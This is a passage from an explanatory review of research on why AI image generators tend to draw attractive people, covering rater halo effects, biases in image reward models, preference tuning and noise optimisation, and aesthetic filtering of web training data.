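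Haslett also describes the results of a request for "ugly" women, apparently in the Post's test. Most were either quite beautiful women with slightly messy hair or grotesque figures with hollow cheeks and eyes set much too far apart. A few were just old and unkempt. She also quotes a Reddit user who gave DALL·E detailed descriptions of an unattractive character and kept getting attractive ones. These anecdotes show that the problem occurred but not how often.

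Kwon, Yun and colleagues (2025) studied this more systematically in *Draw an Ugly Person*, although they tested something slightly different from what the title suggests. They asked ChatGPT 12 times for 15 values or characteristics associated with "ugly", and kept the 13 words that came up at least four times. Most of these describe character, such as arrogant, cruel, dishonest and selfish. Only a few, such as asymmetrical and grotesque, describe looks. Asking for "values" probably encouraged this.

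In April 2025 they gave the words to ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini in three kinds of prompt. The first asked for a person with the trait, such as a cruel person, and the second for a person with the opposite trait. The third asked for a person with the original trait "within the context of ugliness", without defining ugliness. Each system produced four images per prompt, for a total of 624, which the researchers sorted by apparent age, sex, ethnicity, cleanliness and clothing.

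The people drawn for the negative traits were mostly white men. Adding the context of ugliness made them older and dirtier. Among 16 arrogant people, for instance, the number of young adults fell from 11 to three and the number of seniors rose from one to five. Every cruel, intolerant or selfish person drawn with that context was white. The opposite traits produced cleaner people who were nearly all young adults, more often women and more ethnically varied.

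This seems to conflict with the low scores that Alvero and colleagues found for Nigerian and Black faces, but the two studies measured different things. Kwon and colleagues left ethnicity open and recorded whom the systems drew, while Alvero and colleagues specified ethnicity and measured how attractive the faces were. A generator can avoid drawing Black people as villains and still make its Black faces less attractive than its white ones.

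To draw ugly people, the systems Kwon and colleagues tested relied heavily on old age, dirt and rough or asymmetrical features. These conventional signs of ugliness are of little use to someone who wants a picture of a clean, healthy 25-year-old with a plain face. Kwon and colleagues did not have anyone rate attractiveness, so we can't tell from the images whether the systems succeeded in drawing ugly people.

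There is better evidence that generators respond to the word "unattractive" itself. Alvero and colleagues ran the Stable Diffusion faces from Doh and colleagues through their three scoring programs, and all three scored the faces requested as attractive far above those requested as unattractive. So both versions of Stable Diffusion changed the faces in the requested direction. But a realistic plain face and a distorted one can both score low, so the result does not rule out the grotesque figures that Haslett describes.

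The clearest example for 2026 models comes from Mannering and colleagues, who blurred an attractive face made by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave it to GPT Image 2 with a request for an unattractive face. The model produced one that kept the structure of the original, so at least one current generator can draw unattractive people. But this was a single example, and the blurred picture already supplied the layout of the face. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed from a text prompt alone, or what it would draw if asked only for an average face.

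## Do raters mark attractive faces as better images?

Preference tuning could make generated people better-looking if raters favour attractive faces when they compare images. A small experiment by Mannering and colleagues suggests that they do, even when asked to judge image quality. It is less clear how strong this tendency is, or how much it affects leaderboards that rank image generators.

### The halo effect

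People tend to assume that good-looking people have other good qualities, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster published the classic study in 1972, in which college students judged the characters of attractive and unattractive students from photographs (Feingold, 1992). Dion (1990), in *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness*, recalls that they rated the attractive people as having more desirable personalities and expected them to do better in most areas of life. She suspects that most people, if asked, would have denied judging character by looks.

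Attractive and unattractive people may also differ in other ways, such as expression or grooming. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, largely avoided this problem by comparing people with themselves. They used photographs of 462 people, each with a second version made with a beauty filter, which smooths the skin and reshapes the features. Each of 2,748 participants rated ten pictures, never saw the same person twice, and did not know about the filter. The filter raised the average attractiveness rating from 3.57 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale. It also raised ratings for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness.

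The effect on some of these ratings weakened as faces became more attractive. Each extra point of attractiveness went with 0.30 more points of perceived intelligence among the original photographs, but only 0.12 among the filtered ones. Gulati and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain level, more beauty adds little. The effect on perceived sociability, however, hardly changed. If ratings of images level off as ratings of intelligence do, avoiding plain faces would improve a generator's ratings more than making attractive faces exceptional.

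Generated faces can also produce a halo effect. Alvero and colleagues found that job applicants with very attractive generated faces on their profiles were rated slightly more hireable and trustworthy, but did not get significantly more interviews.

All these studies asked people to guess at qualities that a photograph can't show, so participants may have relied on looks because they lacked other information. Someone judging the quality of an image has less need to guess, because they can see the image. If an attractive face still raises the rating, it is affecting their judgement of something visible.

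### Ranking photographs as if they were generated

To test this, Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and kept 47 after excluding those who withdrew consent or didn't finish the survey. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces and believed that every face was AI-generated. One group ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference".

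In fact, two of the four faces in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The other two came from a version of the image generator RelayDiffusion for CelebA-HQ faces. After ranking the faces, participants rated each one from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. The researchers then revealed the deception and let participants withdraw their answers.

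The main analysis leaves out the generated faces and compares only the two photographs in each set. A generator's mistakes, such as misshapen eyes, can make a face less attractive and the picture worse, so a participant who cared only about quality would still tend to rank attractive generated faces higher. Photographs don't contain these mistakes, so the mistakes can't explain why a participant prefers the more attractive of two photographs.

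For each set, the researchers subtracted the participant's attractiveness rating for the lower-ranked photograph from their rating for the higher-ranked one. They averaged these differences for each participant, so that each person counted once in the test rather than 20 times. If attractiveness were unrelated to ranking, the averages should scatter around zero.

Raters in both groups leaned towards the more attractive photograph, and the lean was larger under the aesthetic instruction. The p-value was 0.0018 for the fidelity instruction and 0.0006 for the aesthetic one. If attractiveness had no connection to raters' choices, chance would produce a lean at least as strong as the one under the fidelity instruction in about two of every thousand such studies. These p-values are good evidence that the tendency exists, but they don't show how large it is or how often the more attractive photograph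 was chosen.

Participants also tended to rank faces higher when they found them trustworthy, although the evidence for this was weaker. This may be the same effect, since the beauty filter in Gulati and colleagues' study made people look both more attractive and more trustworthy.

Familiarity had no significant association with ranking. This is somewhat reassuring, because the study used celebrity photographs and participants might have favoured faces they recognised. But with only 47 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

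### What else could explain the result?

Two photographs without generator errors can still differ in quality. One celebrity might be posing under studio lights while another squints into a camera flash. Good lighting makes the face more attractive and the photograph better, so a participant who ranks the well-lit portrait higher may be answering the fidelity question correctly.

Mannering and colleagues assume that the photographs have comparable fidelity, but they checked only for blur. Only 0.38% of CelebA-HQ photographs are labelled "blurry", and none of the photographs in the study are. The photographs could still differ in lighting, pose and background. A better test would show raters two versions of the same photograph that differ only in the shape of the face.

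The researchers acknowledge that the order of the questions is another problem. Participants ranked the faces before rating their attractiveness, so someone who had just put a face first might have called it attractive to be consistent. Attractiveness ratings from a separate group would avoid this. CelebA-HQ already labels each photograph as attractive or not, so a rough version of this check would need no new participants.

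Using each participant's own ratings also makes it harder to tell what would happen when developers pool many people's votes. If half the participants found face A more attractive, half preferred face B, and everyone ranked their own favourite higher, the test would show a strong connection between attractiveness and ranking, yet A and B would get equal numbers of votes. Pooled votes would favour one kind of face only if people shared a taste for it.

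People share many of these tastes. In the audit by Alvero and colleagues, scoring programs built from one group's judgements agreed moderately well with another group's ratings. The bias in pooled votes is therefore probably real, but smaller than each person's bias towards the faces they like.

It's also unclear how well the result applies to ordinary preference data. Celebrity portraits probably include few very plain faces, so a more varied set might produce a larger effect. But the participants had no prompt to check the pictures against, and having one might make the effect smaller. Raters who also have to check whether a picture shows a nurse holding a red umbrella may pay less attention to the nurse's face.

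### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues used the same rankings to ask whether attractive faces could distort a leaderboard. Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each competitor has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one will beat the other:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

Here R_a and R_b are the two ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry rule on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. After each contest, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser drops by the same amount. P is the winner's predicted chance of winning, so an unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one. K sets how fast ratings change.

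The researchers treated photographs and generated faces as two competing teams and used participants' rankings to decide each contest. Both teams started at 1500 points, and K was 64, so the winner of the first contest gained 32 points. One simulation matched the less attractive photographs against the more attractive generated faces, and the other matched the more attractive photographs against the less attractive generated faces. The researchers ran each simulation 10,000 times, randomizing the order of contests each time.

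| Contest | Attractiveness, real vs generated (0–100) | Average final Elo, real vs generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive photographs vs more attractive generated faces | 34.1 vs 67.9 | 1438.1 vs 1561.9 | Generated faces lead by 124 |
| More attractive photographs vs less attractive generated faces | 63.5 vs 53.7 | 1505.8 vs 1494.2 | Photographs lead by 12 |

Under the Elo formula, a 124-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 67%, and a 12-point lead to about 52%. The more attractive team won both contests, though the photographs' lead was very narrow. If participants had cared only about whether a picture was real or generated, the same team should have won both times. Among participants who received the fidelity instruction, the generated faces stayed about three points ahead in the second contest.

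The attractiveness gap was about 34 points in the first contest and only 10 in the second, so the two were not symmetrical. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead when both teams were equally attractive, which corresponds to winning about 53% of contests. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two results, but it suggests that participants gave the photographs little or no credit for being real.

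This weakens one of the paper's stronger claims, that attractiveness can override image fidelity. The researchers ran a program that detects AI-generated images, and in 87 of the 100 sets it rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake than the photographs. But a program may detect differences that people can't see. If participants thought the generated faces looked about as good as the photographs, there was little difference in fidelity for attractiveness to override. The simulation gives some evidence that attractiveness can decide between images of similar visible quality. It is weaker evidence that people will choose an attractive face with obvious defects over a plain face with none.

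The results are also less precise than they look. The published margin of error is only 0.6 points for each team, but it measures how much the average would change if the researchers reshuffled the same contests. It doesn't include the uncertainty from asking only 47 people.

The researchers say that their simulation demonstrates a possible weakness and does not measure the distortion in any existing leaderboard. They chose the faces to differ in attractiveness, and every contest was between two faces. On a public leaderboard, users write their own prompts, and many of the pictures contain no people. If one vote in ten were about a portrait, and the model with prettier faces won 67% of those votes and half of the rest, its overall lead would be about 12 points instead of 124.

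Even a lead of that size could reverse the order of two closely matched models, and Alvero and colleagues found, using human ratings, that generators differ in how attractive they make people. To find out how much this matters, someone would need to take actual leaderboard votes on portraits and have separate raters judge how attractive the faces are.

### Do attractive faces look more real?

A developer could try to avoid the bias by asking raters which picture looks more real, but this would not fully work if attractive faces also seem more real.

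In *Too beautiful to be fake*, Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025) tested whether raters mark attractive faces as better images. They showed participants 109 photographs of people with neutral expressions, each for half a second, and asked them to rate the faces for attractiveness, beauty, trustworthiness and familiarity. Then they told participants that about half the faces were AI-generated, showed them all again, and asked how real or fake each one seemed. Every face was real, but the 145 participants in the final analysis judged an average of 44% of them to be fake.

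Men were more likely to judge a face real if they found it more attractive. Women were more likely to judge a face real if they found it attractive or unattractive than if they found it in between. These results cover only faces that matched the participant's sexual orientation, such as women's faces for heterosexual men.

The study avoids two weaknesses of the ranking experiment. Participants rated attractiveness before they knew they would have to spot fakes, so they could not have adjusted their ratings to fit their later answers. The researchers also repeated the analysis with the attractiveness scores supplied with the photographs, which came from other people, and the connection held for men but not for women.

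However, attractiveness explained only about 2% of the variation in whether participants judged a face real, and the relationship was not linear for women. Mannering and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a strong linear relationship. Makowski and colleagues themselves conclude that attractiveness was not the main influence on these judgements.

Makowski and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tucciarelli and colleagues in which people thought artificial faces looked less real if other raters had found them more attractive. This could be because very attractive generated faces sometimes look too smooth or regular. Realism may also make people like a face more. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* cites studies in which more realistic faces received more favourable ratings.

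Asking raters about realism could therefore introduce some of the same bias, at least for some raters and some kinds of face. Half a second is also little time to look for signs of a fake. Raters with unlimited time may rely more on visible errors and less on attractiveness, but this experiment did not test that.

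## Does training on ratings make generated people more attractive?

Training on ratings has made generated people more attractive in the models researchers have tested. Most of the reward models tested give higher scores to attractive faces, and generators trained or steered toward those scores produce better-looking people. In one experiment, this happened even when the prompt asked for an unattractive face. But the most direct tests used small or old generators, so they show that preference tuning can have this effect without showing how large it is in current commercial systems.

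### Which faces get high scores

A reward model can pass raters' preference for attractive faces on to a generator only if its scores reflect that preference. Mannering and colleagues tested this by editing portraits and measuring how the scores changed. They took 100 faces from CelebA-HQ, the celebrity collection they also used in their user study, and edited them with a diffusion autoencoder, a program that converts a face into a list of numbers, shifts the numbers in a chosen direction and turns them back into a picture. CelebA-HQ labels its photographs for 40 attributes, such as "attractive", "young", "chubby" and "wearing hat", and the researchers aimed to change one attribute at a time. They made four edits of random strength for each attribute of each face, which gave 16,000 images.

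The researchers scored every image with five reward models and two other scoring programs, using the caption "a photo of a face". The reward models were PickScore, ImageReward, two later versions of HPS (HPSv2.1 and HPSv3) and MPS, which is also fitted to human comparisons. Of the 40 attributes, "attractive" had the highest correlation with the score for four of the five reward models. The correlation was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, where "pointy nose" tied with it. For ImageReward, "attractive" came fourth, at 0.30. Making a face chubbier lowered the scores from MPS and both versions of HPS, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.58.

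The other two programs served as controls because Mannering and colleagues class them as not trained on human preference data. CLIP measures how well a picture matches a text, and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor rates how good a picture looks, regardless of the prompt. "Attractive" was not among the five strongest correlates for either program. Developers made several of the reward models by training CLIP further, so comparing those models with CLIP is close to a before-and-after comparison. The correlation with attractiveness was at most 0.27 for CLIP and about 0.5 to 0.7 for most of the models also trained on human choices.

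Because the researchers set the strength of each edit at random, the edits must have caused the changes in score. It's less clear which part of an edit was responsible. Pushing a face toward "attractive" may also make it younger or smoother, and Mannering and colleagues concede they can't rule this out. The editing program may also produce cleaner pictures in one direction than in the other.

They therefore looked at unedited photographs too, using only HPSv3 because most of the other reward models had learned from generated images alone. HPSv3 scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both the human beauty ratings in the SCUT collection and the "attractive" label in CelebA-HQ. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Some of that could reflect better lighting or posing, as in the user study.

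The researchers also predicted HPSv3 scores from all 40 CelebA-HQ labels at once, using LASSO regression. This method drops the less useful labels as a penalty increases. "Attractive" remained until the penalty reached 0.63, whereas all the other labels had dropped out by 0.25, the last being "wearing hat". The other labels, including youth and make-up, therefore added comparatively little to the prediction beyond "attractive".

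In practice, developers score an image against a user's prompt, which is usually more specific than "a photo of a face". When Mannering and colleagues had a language model write a caption for each edited image, the correlation with attractiveness generally shrank but did not disappear, except for ImageReward. The correlation was also weaker in ordinary generated portraits. They made 10,000 portraits with each of five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a small version of FLUX.2, and scored each portrait against its own prompt with the four most biased reward models. The 20 correlations between score and predicted attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, averaging about 0.22.

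Someone comparing a few pictures would hardly notice a correlation of 0.22, but training with a weak KL penalty could still amplify it.

The scores can also favour an attractive face that has visible faults. Mannering and colleagues compared an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an unattractive one that GPT Image 2 made from a blurred copy of it. The older model's picture has misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and overly smooth skin, while the newer model's has no obvious defects. PickScore, HPSv2.1, MPS and ImageReward all gave the older model's picture a higher score. This is only one pair, but it is more direct evidence than the simulated leaderboard that attractiveness can outweigh image fidelity.

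### Training a generator on the scores

These correlations don't show what happens when a generator trains on the scores. Brighter colours or finer detail might be easier ways to raise a score, in which case the faces would hardly change. Finding out requires comparing the faces a generator produces before and after the training.

Mannering and colleagues did this with two methods, AlignProp and DRaFT. Because a reward model is itself a neural network, a developer can trace its score backwards, through the picture and into the generator, to calculate how a small change in each of the generator's weights would affect the score. Both methods then change all the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score. DRaFT can save computation by tracing the score through only the last few denoising steps, and the researchers used just the final one. Since both methods change the weights, they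 affect every picture the generator makes afterwards.

The researchers used AlignProp to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 scores. The training prompts came from the HPS project's dataset, which draws on prompts typed by ordinary users, so the tuning was not restricted to portraits. They also used DRaFT and PickScore to tune a small diffusion model that generates only celebrity-style faces. Training lasted three epochs (rounds), and they generated 5,000 images after each one. A separate program predicted how attractive the faces were, from 0 (least) to 1 (most), and the average trended upwards for both models.

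The researchers compared each generator with its own earlier versions, which gives much better evidence of cause than a correlation would. It doesn't prove that attractiveness raised the reward, though. The sample pictures also had fewer visible errors after tuning, and repairing a distorted eye makes a face both more attractive and more realistic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attractiveness from that of realism.

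Tuning also changed faces in ways unrelated to repairing errors. The researchers generated 1,000 faces from the same starting noise before and after the DRaFT tuning, then used a program to classify their age, sex and race. The faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and those classified as non-white before tuning were often classified as white afterwards. Predicted attractiveness also varied less after tuning, which Mannering and colleagues attribute partly to many faces already being near the top of the scale.

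### Changing only the starting noise

Noise optimisation (ReNO) raises a reward model's score without changing the generator. It generates a picture from a sample of starting noise, calculates how a small change in the noise would affect the score, makes the change, and repeats:

ε_new = ε + η∇[K(ε) + λR(G(ε, p), p)]

Here ε is the noise, p is the prompt, G(ε, p) is the resulting picture and R is its reward. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the expression in brackets rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. K is a regularisation term on the noise, and λ sets the weight of the reward.

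This makes the effect of the reward model easier to isolate. The generator is not trained during the process, so it could already produce every face that comes out. Only the noise changes, in whichever direction raises the score.

Mannering and colleagues gave three fast, small generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and applied 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1. Average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 across 5,000 pictures from PixArt-α, and from 0.49 to 0.69 on SDXL-Turbo. They report that SD-Turbo's pictures also showed unattractive faces at first, as prompted, and then shifted toward attractive ones.

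The average HPSv2.1 score for PixArt-α rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces stopped matching the prompt, even though HPSv2.1 received the same prompt throughout. HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure prompt adherence as well as appeal, so the score should have fallen if adherence had counted for enough.

That increase is about seven times the standard deviation of PixArt-α's original scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, no realistic number of attempts with random noise would produce a picture that scored so high. On SDXL-Turbo, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.69, an increase of about two standard deviations, which roughly one ordinary picture in 50 would reach. The SDXL-Turbo result is therefore a better guide to what might happen if someone generated a few dozen pictures and kept the highest-scoring one.

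In a longer run, the researchers applied 50 steps to 100 PixArt-α pictures for each of three prompts, which asked for an unattractive face, an attractive face or just a face. Predicted attractiveness rose for all three, and almost all the faces ended up looking very attractive. Of the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male. Most stayed in the same age group, but nearly all that changed became younger.

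These experiments did not run ReNO with a score unrelated to human taste, so they don't show how much of the rise in predicted attractiveness comes from HPSv2.1 in particular. If the first pictures were rough, almost any process that cleaned them up might have produced a rise.

### Clothing, race and sex

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Bias at the End of the Score*, though they were studying other changes in the generated people. They ran ReNO for 100 steps on SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α. They used three reward models, CLIP, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor and a baseline score that depends only on the amount of fine detail in a picture.

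The first test was for sexualised content. The prompts asked for full-body photos of men and women, often with a stated race and an everyday activity such as eating a pizza or holding a book. One program classified each picture as neutral or as showing some degree of sexual content, and another measured how much of the visible person was bare skin. Optimising for PickScore raised both measures more than optimising for any other score did. The share of pictures with sexual content rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and the increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. Some of the optimised pictures showed nudity or sexualised poses that the prompt had not asked for.

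This could be connected to PickScore's training data, which came from anonymous users typing whatever they wanted. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier study that found child sexual abuse material in that dataset. If raters prefer sexual images, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score such images higher, and may then do so even for innocent prompts. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test this explanation.

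The second experiment tested whether optimisation changes a person's apparent race or sex. For prompts such as "photo of a doctor", one-step generators rarely draw some groups, so the researchers searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that mentioned neither race nor sex. They covered 15 occupations, four racial groups and two sexes, although the search did not always succeed. They then ran ReNO and compared the people before and after. They classified each picture by using CLIP to find which group of portraits in the Chicago Face Database it most resembled. They chose that database because the people in it had reported their own race and gender.

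Of the people who looked non-white at the start, 89.2% looked white at the end under HPS, 76.1% under ImageReward and 36.2% under CLIP. Under both HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of Black people changed to white, while white people overwhelmingly stayed white.

The generators' own tendencies might explain some of this. The researchers had searched for unusual noise that made a generator draw someone it would rarely draw for that prompt. Almost any further change to the noise might return the picture to the generator's usual doctor, who is probably white. If that were the whole explanation, the choice of score should have made little difference, but HPS changed far more people than CLIP did. When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, non-white people mostly kept their apparent race, and under HPS and ImageReward some people from other groups came to look Black. The scores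 must therefore cause much of the shift.

Abdel Magid and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored existing sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or sex. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of white people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the caption used a negative word such as "dishonest". Prompt adherence is therefore an unlikely explanation, because pictures of white people would have to match both positive and negative descriptions better.

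Some of these biases may come from something other than raters' preferences. When a caption named an occupation, images tended to score higher if they showed the gender that holds most of those jobs in the US. A reward model can therefore also favour what is typical, perhaps because CLIP had already learned these associations from pictures and text on the web. Training on the scores would then push outputs toward a stereotype even if raters had no preference for it.

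The two ReNO studies found seemingly conflicting changes in the sex of generated people, but they used different reward models and prompts. Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 and PickScore with prompts about faces, and found that men often became women. Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts about occupations, and found that more than 39% of women became men under ImageReward and more than 26% under CLIP.

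Their face-editing audit also fits the other study's result for CLIP. Making a face more male raised its CLIP score, and adding lipstick or heavy make-up lowered it. ImageReward scores fell when the researchers added a necklace and rose when they made eyebrows bushier, which points the same way, though less clearly. Preference tuning therefore does not always make people more feminine, and the direction of the change seems to depend on the reward model and perhaps the prompt.

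### Requests for unappealing pictures

The ReNO result for unattractive faces suggests that a reward model can undo an explicit request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this more broadly by requesting "anti-aesthetic" pictures, their term for pictures that break conventional standards of beauty. They had a language model add two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours, blur or a negative mood, to each of 300 captions of everyday scenes. Several generators then made one picture from each original caption and another from its altered version.

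For each pair, the researchers checked which picture a reward model scored higher when given the altered prompt. They took the correct answer from a large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with human raters, and left out ties. HPSv3 scored the better match higher only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. CLIP and BLIP, two image–text models without preference training, did so 91% and 97% of the time, so the prompts were not too complicated for a small model to match with the right pictures.

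The first version of HPS was right 84% of the time, HPSv2.1 57% and HPSv3 38%. Guo and colleagues suggest that one reason is how HPSv3's developers selected their data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and the developers kept only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' shared choice exceeded 95%. This makes the data less noisy but also removes many of the choices on which people's tastes differ.

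HPSv3 made a similar error with real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 pictures from professional photography sites whose blur, grain or harsh exposure appeared to be deliberate. They then used an image generator to make a version of each scene without the unusual style. Although the prompt asked for that style, HPSv3 scored the generated version an average of 5.9 points higher than the photograph, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15.

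Guo and colleagues also used faces, generating happy people and editing the pictures to make the same people look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. HPSv3 was right 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. Expression is easier to check than attractiveness, so this is clearer evidence that a reward model can penalise a face for matching the prompt.

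To see whether generators inherit the problem, the researchers compared tuned models with their base versions. DanceFlux is a version of the open generator Flux Dev tuned on a combination of HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, the image DanceFlux generated from an anti-aesthetic prompt matched that prompt no better than its image from the ordinary caption did. Flux Dev failed in this way significantly less often. DanceFlux also generated happy faces on request but usually failed to generate angry, frightened or sad ones, whereas Flux Dev was about equally good at all four.

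The result was more mixed for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which developers tuned on PickScore. After tuning, its anti-aesthetic pictures looked more conventionally appealing. HPSv3 scored them about 2.8 points below its ordinary pictures, compared with 5.2 points below before tuning. But the vision-language model's judgements showed no significant fall in how often the generator moved in the requested direction (p = 0.57). The tuned model apparently still followed the instructions, but less strongly.

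Not all preference tuning has this effect. Flux Krea's developers tuned it to their own team's taste instead of a general standard. It handled these prompts better than any other Flux model in the test, which Guo and colleagues think is because its developers started from a rawer version of Flux and tuned it lightly. Google's Nano Banana did best overall, with a gap of 9.4 points between its ordinary and anti-aesthetic pictures.

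### How biased is each reward model?

The three studies tested some of the same scoring models for different biases. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Scoring model | Correlation with an "attractive" edit | Non-white people who came to look white | Higher score for the better match to an anti-aesthetic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | – | 38% |
| HPSv2 or v2.1 | 0.68 | 89% | 57% |
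| MPS | 0.49 | – | 71% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76% | 76% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | – | 85% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 0.27 or less | 36% | 91% |

ImageReward looks like the least biased reward model in the study by Mannering and colleagues, which measured the effect of attractiveness, and one of the most biased in the study by Abdel Magid and colleagues, which measured the effect of race and sex. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. A developer who switched to ImageReward to get plainer faces might get them but still lose most of the Black faces.

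PickScore has a strong attractiveness bias but was fairly good at recognising requested flaws, so it may favour attractive faces mainly when the prompt doesn't mention looks. In the ReNO experiment, Mannering and colleagues tested the "unattractive face" prompt only with HPSv2.1, which did little better than chance in the test by Guo and colleagues. Optimising for PickScore might override the same request less completely.

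### Do the results apply to current generators?

The most direct evidence about attractiveness comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), a model that draws only faces, and three generators built for speed. Guo and colleagues tested larger tuned models, but they measured style and emotion instead of attractiveness. The effect is probably not confined to weak models, because the bias is in the scores. But a stronger generator might start with fewer errors and plainer or prettier faces, so the size of the change could be quite different.

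The attractiveness figures also depend on a program that Mannering and colleagues trained on the SCUT ratings and on yes-or-no "attractive" labels for celebrity photographs. It agreed with those labels 81% of the time. Nobody rated the faces from the tuning or ReNO experiments, so a rise from 0.15 to 0.87 shows that the program scored the faces as more attractive, but not how much better-looking people would find them. The audit by Alvero and colleagues showed that such programs don't always match human ratings. The example pictures from ReNO make a complete mismatch unlikely, but a few hundred human ratings of the faces before and after tuning would show how much more attractive people find them.

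The strength of the optimisation probably matters most. ReNO optimises a single image for a single score, whereas developers often combine several scores and limit how far the model can drift from its base version. DanceFlux shows that adding CLIP to the reward doesn't necessarily preserve prompt adherence, but other combinations might. Some developers may also reward attractiveness on purpose, as the Qwen team did with its portrait reward model, which could make the effect larger than in these experiments.

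Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has used preference tuning. Even on the open-weight leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues could confirm it for only ten of the 18 models in August 2026. Three had not been tuned this way, and the documents for the other five were unclear. For closed systems such as Midjourney or GPT Image 2, outsiders can measure the generated faces but can't compare them with faces from the same model before tuning.

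## What else could make generated faces attractive?

Preference tuning can't be the only reason generated people look good. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 came out in 2022, before researchers released the first human preference model for images. In the audit by Alvero and colleagues, faces from version 1.5 outscored photographs by 1.57 standard deviations under the SCUT scoring program and 1.05 under the MEBeauty program, both above the average for the generators. Version 2.1 was close to average, at 1.22 and 0.92. Only four images from each version had human ratings, so this evidence depends on the scoring programs. But it suggests that much of the gap can arise before anyone tunes a model on raters' choices.

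### Flattering photographs on the web

Even a perfect base model will draw unusually good-looking people if its training pictures over-represent them, as web pictures probably do. People post the photographs they look best in, and some edit them first. Shops and stock-photo agencies hire models, and photographers take far more pictures of celebrities than of most other people.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined the sources of about 1.2 billion captioned images from LAION-5B, the web collection behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion. Just 25 websites supplied about 36% of the images, and most of these sites were online shops, stock agencies such as Getty Images, and web hosts. That fits the explanation, but a shop's pictures may show products rather than people, and the researchers did not rate the faces.

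The effect of editing is easier to estimate. The beauty filter that Gulati and colleagues tested raised attractiveness ratings by 1.44 points on a seven-point scale. If one in five web portraits had been through a filter that strong, the average rating would rise by about 0.3 points. That is about equal to the smallest gap that Alvero and colleagues found in human ratings, so editing on that scale could not explain the larger gaps.

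If selection were the whole explanation, generated faces should be about as attractive as those in similar web photographs, and more attractive than those in portraits taken for research. The comparisons in the audit by Alvero and colleagues only partly fit. Generated faces scored roughly the same as the MEBeauty photographs, which don't come from a studio, and well above the standardised portraits in the Chicago Face Database. But they also scored 1.37 standard deviations above FairFace under SCUT, even though FairFace consists mostly of pictures shared on Flickr. Either the training data contains more polished pictures than FairFace, or something besides selection also raises the scores.

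### Filtering by predicted appeal

Developers filter the pictures they find on the web before training on them. For the first Stable Diffusion models, they chose pictures partly by using the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, a program from LAION, the non-profit that compiled LAION-5B. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the program as predicting people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

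The predictor first uses CLIP to turn a picture into a list of numbers. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. According to Taylor and colleagues, the weights come from ratings of three sets of images:

| Images rated | Number | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from an online competition site | 255,530 | Members of the site, about 210 ratings per image |
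| Generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts, usually one rating per image |
| Web images containing logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts, usually one rating per image |

LAION says that an earlier version was trained on only 4,000 images, which people had rated from 0 to 10 for being "good looking or not". These ratings were for the whole picture. For the later version, Schuhmann tried several designs and kept the one whose top-ranked pictures he found most appealing, even though some others predicted the ratings slightly more accurately.

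LAION-5B has 2.37 billion images with English captions. About a quarter of them, roughly 600 million, scored 5 or higher, and the developers of Stable Diffusion V1 trained on that subset.

Here, rater taste influenced the model before any preference tuning. Stable Diffusion V1 counts as a base model, but the pictures it learned to reproduce were chosen using a prediction of what people like. In the town example, this is like voters throwing out most of the portraits before a painter faithfully copies the rest.

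Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor to find out what it favours. For the web images, they compared captions using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score))]

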